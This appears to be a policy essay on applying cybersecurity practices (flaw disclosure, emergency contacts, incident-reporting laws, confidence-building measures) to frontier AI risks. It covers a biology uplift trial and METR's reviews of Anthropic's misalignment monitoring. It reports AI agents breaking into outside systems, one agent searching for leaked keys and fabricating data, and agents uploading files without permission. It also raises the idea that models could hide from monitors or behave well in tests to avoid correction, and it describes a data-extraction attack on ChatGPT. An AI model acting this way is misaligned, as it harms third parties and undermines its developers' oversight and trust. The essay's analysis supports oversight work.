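Quick repair is the protection that carries over least well to biology. Engineers can close a switch or restore a backup after a cyberattack, but they can't undo the spread of a contagious disease. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the disease had killed more than a million people. Loss of control over an AI falls somewhere between cyberattacks and disease. A developer that notices a problem can stop an agent on its own servers within minutes, but stopping it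 would be much harder if the model had copied itself elsewhere or if essential services had come to depend on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

Preparation for all three dangers has begun but is patchy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in the filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse.

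The search for runaway agents has had gaps too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff found a fourth case, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but detecting a break-in seven months after it happened can only help limit future ones.

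The cyber record is therefore fairly reassuring about AI-aided hacking, less so about biological weapons, and barely reassuring about loss of control. This doesn't show that loss of control is likely, because a missing protection matters only if the danger is real, and showing that it is real requires direct evidence.

### The direct evidence from 2026

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI models specialized for cyber attacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). As with the accusations over NotPetya, agreement among such close allies is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. Their agencies also have budgets to defend, as Panetta did.

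But the warning was about a capability, which makes it more modest than a prediction of catastrophe and easier to check. It was also close to what people could already see. Mythos Preview had appeared in April, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Neither was built only for attack, but both could carry out attacks. The warning held up well on what AI could do, but it gave little guidance on how much damage would follow, which is what the old cyber warnings got wrong.

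The best experiment on the biological risk gives sceptics more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people with little laboratory experience working in a real laboratory. A random 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on harmless versions of the tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

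Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

The result is also a minor example of experts overestimating a danger. Before it was known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both rates and were wrong that AI would more than double the success rate.

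But the trial gives sceptics only limited support. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

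The trial ended in August 2025, so the models it used are well over a year old. The participants were beginners who worked alone and were given a laboratory and materials. A trained biologist might get more out of AI, and a real attacker would have further problems to solve.

More recent evidence is harder for outsiders to judge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October post in which Amodei says Anthropic has seen "concerning results" in its own trials of the biological help its models give, and has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons. The published trial and Amodei's account could both be right, since Anthropic may have tested newer models or more skilled people. But the potential attempts it blocked may not have come close to producing a weapon.

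The most informative document on loss of control is METR's October review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

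Sceptics can cite this review because METR, an outside group with no product to sell, agreed that the risk was low. People who are worried can cite it too, because the risk was low only as long as causing harm was difficult, and it becomes less difficult as models improve. The second reading matters more for policy, because a rule written now will apply to later models. The review was fairly limited. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it cut nothing.

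METR had access to much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review covered AI that does AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can check them. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

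Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on those who say such AI is safe. Bengio's statement is true, but the same is true of many technologies, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how likely the harm is. METR's finding is more useful because it identifies what currently keeps the risk low and what might change.

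### Findings that should change minds

Both sides could say in advance what would prove them wrong. The officials who predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor seldom did, which is one reason the argument has lasted 35 years. For AI, the following results would be informative:

| Danger | Should worry the sceptics | Should reassure the people who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattacks | An AI-run attack that stops essential services for weeks despite good defences | Open-weight models match Mythos Preview for a year or two, and the damage stays close to that of ordinary ransomware |
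| AI-aided biological weapons | A larger trial with current models finds that AI at least doubles success | The same trial finds little effect, for trained biologists as well as beginners |
| Loss of human control | A model hides from its monitors or keeps running after its developer tries to stop it | Outside evaluators with full access find the risk low because of the safeguards, even for much more capable models |

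None of these would settle the matter alone. Another quiet year should make people only slightly more confident, as Laplace's rule illustrates. A dramatic incident could also mislead people if an agent escaped from a badly configured test but couldn't have done much outside it.

The biology question is probably the easiest to make progress on. If about 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times the size of the 2025 trial, but a small expense for companies that spend billions on training. Researchers would need to repeat the trial as models improve, and preferably publish the results whatever they are.

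## Cybersecurity practices that carry over to frontier AI

Governments can borrow four practices from cybersecurity without first agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. Emergency response teams keep contact lists. Organisations must by law report serious incidents. Rival states take small steps to reduce the risk of misreading one another.

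All four practices depend on people sharing information, but not on agreement about who is to blame or how capable a model should be allowed to become. For example, a hospital can report a break-in without knowing which country the intruders came from, and a developer can fix a flaw in a model while its critics are still calling for a ban.

### Telling the maker first

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets an attacker read saved passwords. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, events usually go roughly like this:

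1. The researcher privately tells the browser's maker. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
2. A deadline starts to run. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. The maker or a coordinator gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about.
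5. The researcher publishes the details, even if the maker has missed the deadline.

A software maker that would rather ignore a report of a flaw knows its customers will hear about the flaw anyway. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publicly disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time.

AI flaws fit this routine less well. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually printed pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could block that instruction, but the model still contained the memorised text, and a different prompt might extract it.

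An AI flaw may also not show up every time. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, a developer that tries it 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as a mistake. Checking a fix also takes many attempts. If the attack still works 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it will fail 300 times in a row.

Models from rival companies often share flaws because the companies train them in similar ways on similar text. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer and publishes it after 90 days may give attackers a method that works on all the others.

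*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of flaw disclosure for AI. It calls for standard reports and rules of conduct for outside researchers, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue people who report in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 existing reporting systems and presents a prototype of the shared system.

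The survey found that flaw reporting was disorganized. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed. There was little sign that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The prototype requires only six answers, and a researcher can send the report to several developers and coordinators at once. It keeps no central store of reports, which is sensible because a database of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

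Longpre and colleagues have so far tested the form mainly by watching researchers fill it in, so nobody knows yet whether it leads to faster repairs. It also doesn't settle how long a finder should wait before publishing. The deadline probably has to run for all affected developers at once, or the slowest could hold up publication for everyone. Developers should have to reduce the risk by then, not eliminate it, and each report should give the number of attempts and successes so that others can measure the reduction.

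Patching is hardest for open-weight models because the person who keeps the old copy may be the attacker, whereas people who don't patch ordinary software mostly endanger themselves.

AI is straining the original practice. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, an automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting in New York, records the head of the Cloud Security Alliance warning of a "vulnerability storm" that hospitals, schools and local governments will struggle to keep up with. A Singaporean official added that attackers may now exploit a flaw within days or hours, instead of the weeks they used to need. A 90-day wait is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw first. Shorter deadlines would reduce that risk but leave less time for repairs, and repairing the weaknesses in cryptography takes years.

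### Someone to call

The CERT Coordination Center began in 1988, after a worm spread through thousands of computers whose owners had no agreed way to warn each other. Most countries now have a national emergency response team. When one team traces an attack to a server abroad, it can send the address and the technical evidence to its counterpart there, which can ask the server's owner to disconnect it. Neither team has to say who it thinks is behind the attack.

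The UN directory of contact points extends this to governments. Each state names officials whom other states can contact about a serious incident, typically a diplomat and a technical specialist. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) reports that a GGE mentioned such contacts in 2013 and that the directory opened eleven years later, in May 2024. By then, 92 states had nominated someone. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) put the number at more than 120 of the 193 UN members by October 2025.

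The UN also tests whether the contacts respond. In June 2024 its disarmament office emailed them and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours, and in March 2025 it helped run the first simulated incident. Dominioni reports that states accepted such exercises more readily as ways to test the directory than as separate measures. Some states objected to using the directory for political judgements about one another's conduct. Keeping such judgements out seems to be part of the directory's appeal. Russia, which denies the cyberattacks that other governments accuse it of, paid for a UNIDIR event on how to improve the directory.

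The directory doesn't include the companies that run frontier models, so a foreign government under attack from an American company's AI agent would still have to go through the US government. Some governments were cautious about proposals for private-sector contact points. Dominioni cites China and the United States, the two main hosts of frontier developers, as examples.

A host government could solve most of this without a new UN agreement. It could require each developer to keep an engineer on call who can stop an agent, and give that engineer's number to the government's own contact point. Companies also need to know whom to warn abroad. OpenAI, for example, reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs. National response teams generally accept reports from anyone, so developers could start using them now.

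Building a second directory for AI would be a mistake. According to the United Nations transcript of the Global Mechanism's July session, Vanuatu pointed out that in a small administration the same few officials have to operate every channel at once. It said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". A 24-hour test is too lenient for AI agents, which can do a lot of damage in a day.

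### What a company has to report

Voluntary contacts don't help when an organisation would rather not disclose an incident. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 therefore requires organisations in important sectors, such as hospitals and power companies, to report significant cyber incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose similar duties on frontier developers. The AI Act requires only that reports come "without undue delay", but the code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed sets deadlines.

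| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (cyber) | An event that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning, and 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or legal rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
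| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

How each law defines a reportable incident matters more than its deadline. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to report it under the EU code but might not have to report it in California. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The intrusion at Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so California's reporting requirement would probably have applied only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

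NIS2 also covers events that could have caused severe harm but didn't, whereas most AI incident categories require that the harm has happened. Covering these near misses matters more for AI, because the AI incidents that worry people most are too severe to wait for.

The two systems also differ in who reports. Under NIS2 it is usually the victim. The authorities should reply within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if asked, and under the directive reporting does not in itself increase the organisation's liability. A frontier developer may be reporting damage that its own agent did to someone else, so it has more to lose by reporting. Neither AI rule requires a developer to tell the foreign government whose system its agent entered, which is what Australia needed.

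On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for publishing cases of model misbehaviour. Under the procedure described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case. The company publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. Kai Chen of OpenAI said the step was voluntary because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is a fair description of public disclosure, but under the EU and California rules, reports go to officials.

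The six cases OpenAI published that day show why voluntary reports are useful. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking. None of this would clearly count as an incident under either law. But OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and therefore how long the public waits to learn about it.

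Sam Altman had called for a wider version of this the day before. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he considered some accidents unavoidable and named the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as models. According to 赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, Altman wanted "a good culture" of transparent accident reporting, but still believed that AI companies could make their models safer without being forced to.

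Aviation is a good model for incident reporting, but it relies on legal obligations. US airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and the board's investigators take charge of the wreckage. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can explain what went wrong without the reports being used against them. Pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an honest mistake. An AI equivalent would need to make reporting mandatory and protect the people who explain what went wrong.

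Yoshua Bengio was more severe, telling the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined an open letter from some 400 scientists calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

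Publishing the full record of a successful break-in is risky because others could use it as instructions. But if developers keep their reports to themselves, they can't learn from each other's failures. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in ten million tasks, and five developers each run two million tasks a month. Each developer would see the failure about once every five months and might take it for a fluke. If they pooled their reports, they would see it about once a month. Developers could share the technical details quickly and in confidence, then, once the danger had passed, publish a plain account of what happened.

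### Small steps between rivals

Confidence-building measures come from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could reach each other in a crisis. In 1975, 35 states agreed to exchange information on major military activities. An army that announces an exercise in advance is less likely to frighten its neighbour into mobilising.

The cyber talks produced a list of eight such measures, starting with the directory. The others are mild, such as exchanging national strategies and holding seminars. According to Dominioni, states resisted anything they considered intrusive, including openness about their hacking capabilities and an international council on attribution. China and the Netherlands were among those who wanted the list to include vulnerability disclosure, but it was also left out.

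*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a UNIDIR study, suggests steps states could take on AI, including a mechanism or database for reporting incidents, shared advice on testing, talks between armed forces about situations that could escalate, and a UN expert group to work out further measures. At a workshop in May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed ways to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. They also heard that states could agree on measures without first defining AI, since they had agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

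That signal may be the most valuable item for frontier AI. If a runaway American agent entered a Chinese military network, China would have good reason to suspect American spies. A prompt message that identified the agent and explained how to shut it out might prevent retaliation. China might well not believe the message, so it would help if the two governments agreed in advance on what evidence should come with it. Developers would have to supply that evidence. This is the main change from Cold War practice, when the armed forces knew what their own ships and troops were doing.

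The biological weapons treaty shows how these measures weaken over time. Its members are supposed to exchange annual forms about their research, but Puscas reports that few do so consistently, sometimes for lack of staff but more often for lack of will. Some forms contain mistakes or don't match public information, which can reduce trust. The questions have also fallen behind the science, and a form about AI models would go out of date much sooner.

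The Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) is an attempt to share information without waiting for states. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), the French non-profit behind Rice and Lindsey Curtet's report, launched it on 8 July. Its first task is to combine evidence from security companies, researchers and public bodies into a single, regularly updated account of how attackers misuse AI. Its second is to find ways to fund and organise independent expertise, so that more countries can assess what advanced models can do. CyberScoop reports that the organisers also want an international coalition that can respond quickly to AI-related threats.

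The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace* argues for the network on the grounds that no single organization sees all the evidence. A developer sees the requests to its own model, while a security company sees what happened on its customers' networks. The forum planned to present a first AI-Cyber Threat Index in November. An index would give diplomats something to discuss, but a single number can hide how patchy the evidence behind it is.

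At the launch, the Paris Peace Forum named Microsoft as a contributor, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Without those three companies' records, the network will mostly learn about attacks from victims, who often find it hard to tell whether AI was involved. It also focuses on misuse, so it may miss accidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare.

### Accidents that nobody can learn from

One objection to these practices is that they deal with accidents after they happen. Flying became safe because investigators studied one crash after another while airlines kept operating. If an AI accident were bad enough, there might be no later chance to apply its lessons.

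How much we can learn from serious AI incidents depends on how many happen before an irreversible one. Suppose one in a hundred is irreversible. The chance that none of the first 20 is irreversible is then 0.99^20, or about 82%. If one in ten is irreversible, the chance falls to 12%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably rises as models become more capable. Near misses are therefore more valuable than accidents, and incident-reporting laws should cover them.

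Disclosure can also let a developer repair a flaw before it causes harm, but only if somebody finds the flaw. If a model behaved well during testing to avoid correction, testers would have nothing to report.

Even excellent reports don't stop anything by themselves. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots about the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded it only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the deaths to 346. Altman said AI companies should be ready to slow down or stop if they can't proceed safely, which leaves the decision to the company. SB 53 lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but not halt a model. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but only from the EU market, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging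 Face had never been released.
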